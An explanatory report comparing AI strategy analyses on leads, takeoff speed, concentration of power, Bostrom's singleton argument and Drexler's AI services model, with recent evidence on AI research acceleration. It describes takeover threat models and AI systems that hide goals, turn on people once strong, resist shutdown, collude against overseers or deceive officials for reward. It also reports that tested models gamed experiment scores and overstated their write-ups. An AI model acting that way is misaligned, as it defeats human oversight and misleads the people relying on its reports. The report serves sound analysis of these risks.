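# How published AI strategies differ in their assumptions about who leads and how likely misalignment is

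## What the analyses disagree about, and how their assumptions can be compared

Many researchers worry that AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Misaligned systems that were capable enough could gain control over humanity's future, which researchers call AI takeover. Published strategies for reducing this risk address who should build the most capable systems, and they disagree on whether the risk is lower when one actor leads or when many actors hold comparable systems.

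Two proposals from 2026 show how far apart the recommendations are. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, calls for the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly for safety. It argues that when American and Chinese laboratories are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Daniel Kokotajlo wants something close to the opposite. His team, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to slow down. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026), of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be "terrible" and that other companies and countries should be allowed to catch up.

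Anthropic's main fear is authoritarian rule, and much of Kokotajlo's objection to a few powerful owners is political, but both also expect their own arrangement to make misaligned AI less dangerous. Anthropic wants a group of countries ahead, with several companies competing inside it, whereas Kokotajlo is concerned with how few owners hold power. Some plans would merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organisation, tentatively argues against those plans.

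### Basic terms

Polarity is the number of actors that hold the most capable AI systems. A world with one such actor is unipolar, and a world with several of comparable strength is multipolar. Some analyses define "unipolar" much more strictly. *Multipolar Scenarios* (Raemon and Dakara) counts a scenario as multipolar so long as no single AI or agent takes over the world. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) reserves "unipolar" for a world in which one actor could do as it liked even if everyone else united against it, so the years of American dominance after the Cold War still count as multipolar. A company two years ahead of all its rivals might therefore be in a multipolar world by Bales's standard and a unipolar one by a simple count of who has the best systems.

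*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls the extreme case a singleton, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Bostrom wanted a singleton because it could end arms races and solve other problems of global coordination, but feared one because, if it went bad, no other society would be left to outcompete it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform.

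Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. The possibilities discussed range from hours or days to a decade or more. Fast takeoffs usually involve an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI systems do most AI research.

The lead is the number of months by which the front-runner is ahead of the next actor, and it is awkward to measure. Suppose a Chinese model released in October scores 150 on some index of ability, and the best American model scored 148 in January and 153 in April. Matching the Chinese model to the January one gives a gap of nine months, which is too long, and matching it to the April one gives six, which is too short. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's releases and compare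 the lines, but admits that this hides sudden breaks in the trend. The gap can look different when it is given as a percentage. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but a difference that small on a test can still correspond to many months of work.

A decisive strategic advantage is enough technological superiority to dominate all rivals combined, which is much more than a lead. In an online reading group (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He accepted that very fast gains in capability could produce such an advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but saw little reason to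 expect one otherwise.

The last of these terms, the safety tax, is the time, money and computing power that a developer spends to make a system safe. Kokotajlo compares it to seat belts and airbags, since nobody can build a safe car without spending something on safety. In AI, much of the tax is delay, because a developer that uses computing power for safety takes longer to finish a training run. How much delay a developer can accept without falling behind therefore depends on its lead. A developer nine months ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but one that is two months ahead can't unless its rival also takes time for safety.

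### What "concentrated" can mean

Arguments about whether AI is or should be concentrated often go wrong because the word has several meanings. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separated three of them: concentration in the development of models, in the provision of AI services, and in control over what the systems do. Computing power makes a fourth. In plain terms, the word can mean any of these:

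- Few developers. A handful of organisations train the frontier models, the most capable ones in existence.
- Few owners. A handful of firms hold the trained models and sell access to them. These need not be the developers, who may license a model to many other companies or publish it for anyone to run.
- Few controllers of computing power. Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. The think tank CFG, in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, names chip suppliers and data centre owners alongside model developers as the places where power may collect.
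- Few users. A handful of people decide which tasks the systems perform. At the extreme, Barnett imagines every major AI system under the direct orders of the US president; at the other end, billions of people each direct their own.

Barnett illustrates the resulting confusion with two people who seem to contradict each other but are both right. One says that AI is highly concentrated because a few firms dominate its development, while the other says that it is highly decentralised because billions of people choose how to use it. A plan could also deliberately combine concentration and decentralisation. Forethought, for example, sketches a single Western project that does the basic training and safety tests and must then share models close to its best with many private companies, which adapt and sell them.

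A common fear about misalignment is that all powerful AI systems might in effect merge into one agent with one goal. Barnett argues that this requires concentrated control, and that it becomes much less plausible where many users direct the systems to different ends, even if only a few companies train them. His argument depends on users really controlling the systems. But training might leave a model with a goal that it conceals, which Kokotajlo considers quite plausible for very capable systems. If a billion people run copies of that model, the copies all share the goal, whatever tasks the users set. In that case, having few developers can mean having few independent chances to get alignment right.

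"Concentration" and "diffusion" are most useful as names for policies or trends that move frontier development towards one actor or towards many. The public's use of AI is a separate matter, and a single policy can move the two in different directions. In the same paper, Anthropic wants to keep China away from the frontier and to spread American AI as widely as possible through the world economy.

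### Six assumptions behind the verdicts

Whether an author favours concentration depends on what that author believes about the technology and the people who will control it. Some authors state these beliefs. Bales, for example, opens by assuming, without argument, a multipolar world and a pace of change that humans can follow. Other authors leave their beliefs unstated. One reader of the announcement of *AI 2040*, the scenario by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, objected that it assumes American political leaders will by 2028 see AI much as the AI safety community does. Most of the disagreement stems from six assumptions.

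1. Takeoff speed. If takeoff lasts weeks, a small lead may grow into a decisive strategic advantage before anyone can respond, and it matters enormously who is in front. If it lasts years, rivals have time to copy and catch up.

2. The size of the lead. Forethought reasons that the further ahead the United States is, the less incentive it has to race. This has the odd consequence that speeding up American development now could let the country go more slowly later, at the stage when caution counts most. Having the time does not guarantee using it, though. A government that merged its laboratories in order to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

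3. The difficulty of alignment. This is largely a question about the size of the safety tax. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions, and that a few months of work would probably not solve the problem. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent. The estimates are not strictly comparable, since Kokotajlo's supposes that present conditions continue, but the distance between them is large. Both parties are nevertheless wary of a single dominant project, so a shared verdict is poor evidence of shared assumptions.

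4. The trustworthiness of the leader. A leader has to be willing to spend its lead on safety, and it also has to refrain from using its systems to seize power. Anthropic would rely on democratically elected governments and not on the Chinese Communist Party. Forethought worries about the democracies too, and asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had grown powerful enough.

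5. Whether one failure or one success suffices. If a single misaligned system anywhere is enough to cause catastrophe, every additional developer is another chance of disaster. If a single well-aligned system can contain the misaligned ones, every additional developer is another chance of rescue. Much here depends on whether AI makes attack easier than defence.

6. Whether rivals can observe and restrain each other. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan in *AI 2040* as an arms control deal, under which the United States and China can both take their time without worrying that the other is cutting corners. If neither can see what the other is doing, that worry returns. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay devoted to the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to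 coordinate. Observation matters within a country as well: Forethought points out that competing companies have both the expertise and the motive to expose each other's malpractice, and a merger would remove them.

### The test for a deciding assumption

A deciding assumption is one that reverses an analysis's recommendation when it alone is changed. A reader can look for it by changing one of the six assumptions, keeping the other five as the author set them, and checking whether the recommendation reverses.

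An analyst who wants one company to lead might assume that it is twelve months ahead, that making its systems safe would delay it by six months (the safety tax), that it would accept that delay, and that rivals can see what it is doing. If the lead were only nine months, her advice would stay the same, because the lead would still be longer than the delay. But if the company used all twelve months to make its systems stronger, its lead would add nothing to safety, and she would do better to want rivals close behind, where they could expose and restrain it. Her advice therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the leader can be trusted.

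A large enough cut to the lead would also have overturned her advice, since a company three months ahead cannot accept a six-month delay and stay ahead. Almost any argument fails if one of its premises changes enough. The test is therefore informative only when some serious author defends the new value, and it is more informative when a small change is enough to overturn the argument. An analysis may also have two deciding assumptions, or none, if its conclusion changes only when several assumptions change together.

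Forethought's researchers judge that centralisation is probably net bad, but they list ways they might be wrong. A single project might have robust mechanisms for sharing its services and preventing a coup, which would remove their main objection. Or the danger from AI takeover might outweigh the danger from concentrated power. They doubt this, but say they have not modelled it.

A serious weakness of changing one assumption while holding the others fixed is that the assumptions are often linked, so the result can be a world that could never come about. Kokotajlo expects that if governments prevent intelligence explosions and require laboratories to publish their research, other companies and countries will naturally catch up. Takeoff speed, how well competitors can observe one another, and the size of the lead would then all change at once. Forethought raises a similar problem for plans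 to extend the American lead by merging laboratories, because China might respond by merging its own.

Identifying the assumption that decides a disagreement also doesn't show whether it is true, and the scenarios in this literature seldom settle that. Bales compares his own to the work of NASA engineers, who study the plausible ways a mission could fail without claiming that it will. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction" and gives that plan or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* deliberately leaves out any response by the British government, because officials are meant to test policies against the scenarios. The real future may also mix elements of several of them. A long and detailed story can feel likely because it is vivid, although every added detail makes the whole less probable.

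### The position in late 2026

Several American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are at or near the frontier, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The research group Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months and a range of four to 14. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies hold far stronger models internally, so the true lead is uncertain.

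## Bostrom's singleton argument and its dependence on takeoff speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "singleton", made the best-known case that a lead of a few months could let one AI project dominate the world. The argument appears in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. It compares the time separating competing projects with the duration of the takeoff.

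### The argument

Bostrom starts from past technological races, in which the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the first American satellite went up about four months after Sputnik. He expects similar gaps between AI projects.

He then sorts takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's previous chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

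If the takeoff is fast, the first project will almost certainly complete it before the second has begun. For a while it will have the only superintelligence, and it can use that time to prevent anyone else from building one. If the takeoff is slow, several projects will probably go through it at once. No project is then likely to get far ahead, because its rivals have years to copy its methods, hire its staff or steal its secrets, and governments have years to step in. A moderate takeoff could lead to either outcome.

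Bostrom thinks a single winner is possible in many moderate takeoffs too. At some point, which he calls the crossover, AI systems will contribute more to their own improvement than their human developers do. Each improvement then helps produce the next, and the project that reaches the crossover first may widen its lead. It could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

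An actor with such an advantage might not use it. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power for four years and did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom thinks an AI would be less likely to hold back, because human leaders fear heavy losses and disagree among themselves, while an AI with one clear goal might do neither.

Whether a singleton would improve safety depends on its aims. It could end arms races, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for wanting a singleton, and so could delay a dangerous technology until it could be made safe. But if the AI behind the singleton were misaligned, no rival would be left to correct the mistake. Bostrom argues later in the book that great intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A misaligned system might cooperate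 while it was weak and turn on people once they could no longer resist.

### A three-month lead at three speeds

Suppose that two projects go through identical takeoffs, each lasting T months, and that the follower starts L months after the leader (three, for example). Suppose also that a takeoff multiplies an AI's ability a thousandfold at a steady exponential rate. (The thousand is arbitrary, and ability has no agreed unit, but the comparison needs some number.) When the leader finishes, it is 1,000^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. If L is greater than T, the follower has not yet started and the leader has the full thousandfold advantage.

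| Length of takeoff | Where the follower is when the leader finishes | Leader's advantage in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 11 weeks away from starting | 1,000 times |
| One year | 9 months into a 12-month takeoff | 5.6 times |
| Ten years | 117 months into a 120-month takeoff | 1.2 times |

The leader is three months ahead in every row. In the two-week case, it has 11 weeks to act before its rival begins takeoff, whereas in the ten-year case, the rival has nearly finished by the time the leader does.

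The middle row is the most sensitive to the assumption of steady growth. If progress speeds up so that half of the doublings in ability come in the last three months of the year, the leader finishes about 32 times as capable as a follower, rather than 5.6 times. Leaks would lower this figure. Even a leader 5.6 times as capable as each of six equal followers might lack a decisive strategic advantage if the six could pool their efforts.

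### Hanson's objection

In 2008, years before Bostrom's book came out, the economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a single winner in a debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own code might go from unimpressive to unstoppable in weeks or even hours. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that took over the planet. He also thought that an AI that redesigned its own mind would have a kind of feedback that no earlier technology had.

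Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from a vast number of separate tools, skills and facts, and that nobody discovers more than a small share of them alone. Companies and countries also use their gains to make further gains, yet no small firm has ever outgrown the rest of the world this way. A project that kept to itself would miss much of what others discovered, and projects that traded and shared would overtake it.

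Hanson had studied how farming and then industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, and he thought machine intelligence might cause another such jump, after which the economy would double in weeks or months. But he expected many firms to take part in that growth, as they had after industrialisation. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was therefore about how concentrated progress would be.

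### Kokotajlo's reply, and his correction to it

Christiano took a view close to Hanson's, expecting something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even at that pace, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He later restated the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He reasoned that since industrialisation began, a 30-year lead in technology has plausibly been enough to conquer everyone else. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years' worth takes about four months to three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, and a company might keep one through a takeoff of several years by hoarding its discoveries.

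Within months Kokotajlo noticed a serious mistake, described in the review. He had treated a lead in ideas as equivalent to a lead in time. If a company holds 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the company a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo had accounted for faster progress reducing the lead needed for dominance, but he had forgotten that it also shortens the lead the company already has. In this example the two effects cancel out. The required lead falls from 30 years to three and the actual lead from three years to 0.3, so the company still has a tenth of what it needs.

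To get ahead, the company has to keep adding to its private stock of discoveries. Kokotajlo compares competing projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This describes projects that each rely on their own discoveries. If the leader instead makes only 10 percent of the new discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

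With this correction, Kokotajlo concedes a good deal to Hanson, since the more widely a takeoff is shared, the harder it is for anyone to win outright. But he still thought that a company responsible for 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Such a company would not have to fight the American government, because it might take control of the government through lobbying and activism. When a reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo allowed that it might. In that case, dominance depends on the growing distance between the cars, and part of his original argument still holds.

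Leaks are a much bigger problem for Kokotajlo's argument than for Yudkowsky's. A takeoff of days leaves hardly any time to steal anything, but in one that lasts years, a company has to keep its secrets throughout. Kokotajlo thought it could, because spies and disloyal employees would still work at human speed while research accelerated. He also noted that a spy in the Industrial Revolution had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from, whereas a single company is easier to guard.

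Secrecy also puts a project at a financial disadvantage. The project still needs chips, electricity and other people's inventions, and rivals that sell their discoveries will have more money to buy them. Christiano thought this would hold back a secretive project, but Kokotajlo answered that a rich parent company or a government could pay for years of secrecy. The large AI companies have since avoided part of this problem by selling access to their models without revealing how they trained them.

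Everyone in this dispute believes that gains compound, but compounding favours the leader only to the extent that the leader keeps the gains to itself. Yudkowsky expected one system to keep nearly all the benefit of its own improvements, while Hanson expected most of the benefit to spread through the economy.

### Speed, scale and concentration together

Even a fast takeoff may not produce a single winner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, depending on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Scale means how long rapid progress continues, and so how capable the final systems are. Concentration means how far the project can manage without outsiders. A two-week takeoff that stalled slightly above human level would leave rivals time to catch up, and so would one in which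 the project relied throughout on a foreign chip supplier willing to cut it off.

Forethought assumes for this purpose that alignment is achievable and that the project's governing board has the final say over its AI systems. With a large enough technological advantage, the board might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage their AI projects. Other actors could prevent this only by moving quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that events will outpace human institutions, which work on much longer timescales.

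The outcome also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its government has far more physical power and can monitor it and take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking components until it shared its models. A coalition of governments that included the whole chip supply chain would be the hardest to stop. If Forethought is right, a company whose lead is longer than the takeoff would meet Bostrom's condition but could still lose control to the state before using its advantage.

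Forethought argues that if the first project might become a world government, it is more important that governments lead it, that several democracies share control, that the arrangement is temporary, and that countries outside it receive large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty. Without those promises, these countries might steal the models, attack the project or neglect safety to catch up. Forethought does not recommend creating a world government. It claims only that the possibility of one makes these features more desirable, which is consistent with its tentative opposition to a single Western project.

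Bostrom's chapter is also mainly a forecast, so a reader can accept it and dread the result, or reject it and still want countries to set up a singleton by treaty. In the rest of the book, Bostrom advises working on alignment before superintelligence arrives and encouraging projects to collaborate, since projects in a close race have an incentive to spend less on safety.

### Evidence on takeoff speed

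The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors do a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it would succeed half the time.

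Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that doubling rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, and a developer three months ahead of a rival on the same trend would have models that could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long.

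The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the time humans take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

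A larger doubt is whether success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to research, where much of the work is deciding what to try. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from real work inside two companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

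Epoch AI tested research ability more directly by having two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, try to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that humans had recently published, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

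Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training. After Owen and Bye corrected for the slowdown and for results that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how successful and original the work was. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did not fully match it either, so models seem to have difficulty carrying out research ideas as well as coming up with them.

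Neither METR's trend nor Epoch AI's experiment settles whether takeoff will be fast. METR's trend describes the approach to human-level research ability, the point where takeoff starts. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that AI had not reached that point by October, though it covers a single invention and models that their makers have already replaced. The speed of takeoff depends on whether AI systems that improve AI systems keep speeding the process up.

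METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice the historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to three times plausible, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, now expect AI that surpasses the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

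Whether it will compound is less clear. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) splits the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce better models. The first stage looks strong. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

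Davidson is less sure of the second stage, because researchers, human or artificial, need computing power to run experiments, and more labour doesn't create more chips. Progress at Anthropic has doubled without hitting that limit, which is evidence against the strictest versions of the objection, but the limit could still slow progress later. Davidson thinks the evidence favours acceleration but "could go either way", and he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerates beyond that.

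The Anthropic study is also relevant to Kokotajlo's question about hoarding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So at least one leading developer is trying to keep its gains private.

### Takeoff relative to the lead

Bostrom's forecast depends on takeoff being short relative to the lead. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months. If an American project went through takeoff in six months, it would finish before a Chinese follower on the same path had started. If takeoff lasted three years, the follower would be four-fifths of the way through when the American project finished. The leading American companies seem to be closer to each other than that, so one could beat the others outright only if takeoff lasted weeks or if the gains compounded inside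 that company without leaking.

Advice about misalignment depends on how long takeoff is assumed to last compared with the leading project's lead. If takeoff is shorter than the lead, one project will win however many others are competing. The competitors can only make it hurry beforehand and can't restrain it afterwards, so it is better for a careful project to have a long lead and use it for safety work. If takeoff is much longer than any likely lead, several projects will have powerful systems throughout, and some of them may be able to detect and resist a misaligned system built by another. Keeping several projects close together could then help, though they might still fail to stop such a system.

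In 2019, Kokotajlo was responding to Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. Even if he is right about the pace, there might not be a single winner. If takeoff lasted six months and the second project were one month behind the first, the second would be five-sixths of the way through when the first finished.

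## Drexler's AI services model: advanced AI without a single agent

Bostrom's argument about how many projects reach superintelligence also assumes that they build an AI that pursues its own goals across the whole range of human activity. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, challenged that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The report was published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he and Bostrom both worked. Drexler argues that a large collection of limited systems could do everything people want from a superintelligence, and that AI agents (systems that plan and act in the world towards goals) are optional products.

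### Intelligence as a collection of services

A service, in Drexler's sense, does a task that somebody wants done, with limited time and resources. An excellent translator, his favourite example, needs to know chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook and a good deal about human motives to translate a novel. It could know more than any person and still only take in text, output text and stop. Drexler's 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes such a system as superintelligent but not an agent.

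The model's full name is Comprehensive AI Services. "Comprehensive" replaces the "general" in artificial general intelligence. Together, the services can do any task without any single system needing every skill, because one of the services builds new ones.

Drexler argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research, such as inventing training methods, writing tests and designing chips. This process could become an intelligence explosion without any system rewriting itself. He thinks people could steer and monitor the research from outside without slowing it, because a better training method has no effect on the world until somebody builds a product with it.

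He also uses one of Bostrom's claims to argue against another, that systems with a wide range of goals would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. If great intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, as Bostrom holds, it is compatible with small ones, such as translating a page. A system with that goal gains nothing from either behavior, since both would only delay the translation.

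### How services might build a factory

Drexler sketches how services could handle engineering design. Suppose that a health ministry wants a vaccine factory:

1. A conversational service asks what the ministry needs and writes a description. Another service turns this into technical specifications, such as doses per year, purity and maximum cost.
2. Design services propose layouts, and simulation services test them. They repeat this thousands of times, drawing on a library of earlier designs.
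3. Separate critics look for flaws. One of them predicts what people would object to, and rejects a layout that drains waste into a river.
4. The ministry receives several good options. One is cheap but takes three years to build, another takes one year at twice the price, and a third costs a little more than the first but uses far less water. Officials choose.
5. Other services schedule the construction, control the machines and inspect the work. Developers use the results to improve the next version of each service, which they test before release.

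Some of these services act in the world, and those that control machines are agents by most definitions. But none of them has the job of getting the factory built by whatever means work.

An adviser could still manipulate the officials. To prevent this, Drexler proposes changing what developers reward. For example, a plan might be worth 100 to the ministry, which would accept it half the time after an honest account of the risks and 90 percent of the time if the adviser played them down. An adviser rewarded for results would receive an average of 50 for honesty and 90 for deception. If its reward depended only on how well the plan would work once accepted, it would average 100 either way, so deception would not increase its reward. Drexler admits that companies competing for customers may reward appealing advice anyway.

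### Two separate questions about unity

If Drexler is right, advanced AI could have one owner or several, and in either case it could be a single agent or a collection of separate services.

| | Separate services with limited tasks | Broad agents with goals of their own |
|---|---|---|
| **One owner** | A government owns every frontier data centre and runs thousands of services that share no goal | A national project puts one superintelligent agent in charge of research, industry and defence |
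| **Several owners** | A dozen companies sell translation, chip design and drug research | A dozen companies each tell an agent to make as much money as it can |

The government with thousands of services could be a tyranny, but the danger would come from the people who ran it. The dozen companies with money-making agents form a multipolar world in which any of the agents might be misaligned. Those agents might also cooperate against people, especially if the companies all licensed the same model.

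Drexler calls the centralisation of organisations and the structure of AI tasks "only loosely coupled". Many research groups could share in automated research, or one group's private tools could carry it far ahead of the rest. A single leader would be easier to control centrally, while organisations with complementary abilities would depend on each other and could see more of each other's work. Unusually for this literature, he doesn't say which would be safer. He cares much more about whether developers keep their systems separate and their tasks limited than about how many organisations lead.

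### Why separate services would find it hard to collude

Separate systems might still collude against people. Drexler considers a difficult case, in which superintelligent systems answer questions and may lie in pursuit of hidden aims. He argues that collusion is hardest among many different systems that make one-off decisions without seeing what the others do, when one honest participant can expose the rest.

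Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to prefer the second arrangement. The best of several competing proposals is usually better than a single proposal, and critics with different training catch more mistakes. A system that starts each job with no memory of the last can't develop a tacit agreement with the systems it works with, and it needs only the information the job requires.

Extra critics help guard against deception only to the extent that they differ from one another. If ten critics each have an 80 percent chance of going along with a deception, and their choices are independent, the chance that all ten do so is about 11 percent (0.8 to the tenth power). If the ten are copies of one model, see the same information and always choose alike, the chance is still 80 percent.

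One objection is that superintelligent systems could infer each other's existence and come to cooperate through reasoning alone, without communicating. Drexler answers that they would also infer that some of the others are unlike them and are assigned to catch them, which makes joining a conspiracy risky. This is plausible where the systems really differ, but it offers little reassurance about systems with a common origin.

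### What Drexler concedes

Drexler expects people to build general, self-directed agents unless somebody actively prevents it, and thinks that good AI services would make such agents easier to build. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that interacting services might together behave like an agent that nobody designed. In his talk, he says that a learning system with free access to the internet and instructions to make money could lead to "some nasty scenarios".

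Drexler hopes that the world will be ready for a superintelligent agent, because if superintelligent services come first, people can use them to prepare defences. Some services would search for possible attacks, in simulations that favour the attacker, and others would find ways to block them. Governments would then deploy the defences with far more resources than any attacker could have, and watch for anyone building up a physical threat. A superintelligent agent that arrived later would be very capable but would not have a decisive strategic advantage, because its opponents would be superintelligent too.

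This plan works only if the services arrive some time before the agents. Drexler thinks they will, because self-improving agents, unlike services, require conceptual breakthroughs. But if the services include a very good strategic planner, somebody could connect it to other services that carry out its plans. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report, at first thought this would be fairly safe, because one service could spend an hour producing a plan, another could carry out the next step, and neither would have long-term goals. A reader objected that a plan to cure cancer could involve deceiving people. Shah accepted this, but thought that people can inspect a written plan more easily than an agent's intentions. Inspection takes time, however, and someone racing to build the first agent might not allow for it.

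### Do agents outperform tools?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will remove people from the process, partly because they slow it down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

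Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. It can also choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool, and better where action helps.

Drexler accepts the argument about speed for what he calls tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile, and expects AI to take those over. But he argues that strategy can be decided more slowly. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy allows for a very fast response. He adds that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and that senior officials will not want to give up their power. This reply works well for the vaccine factory, where an extra day's thought does little harm,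 but badly for a trading firm.

Gwern's second argument is weaker against Drexler than it looks, because Drexler's model allows for AI that acts. He counts self-driving cars as both agents and services. To refute him, a critic has to show that agents with broad, open-ended goals outperform agents with limited tasks, but much of Gwern's evidence concerns systems that choose their own data or computations within a limited task.

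The short essay *Tools want to become agents* argues that a planner searching for the best use of its owner's resources will count itself among them, perhaps as the most effective one. The best plan for a factory, for example, may be to put the planner in charge. A ministry could refuse such a plan, but it would be at a disadvantage if a rival accepted.

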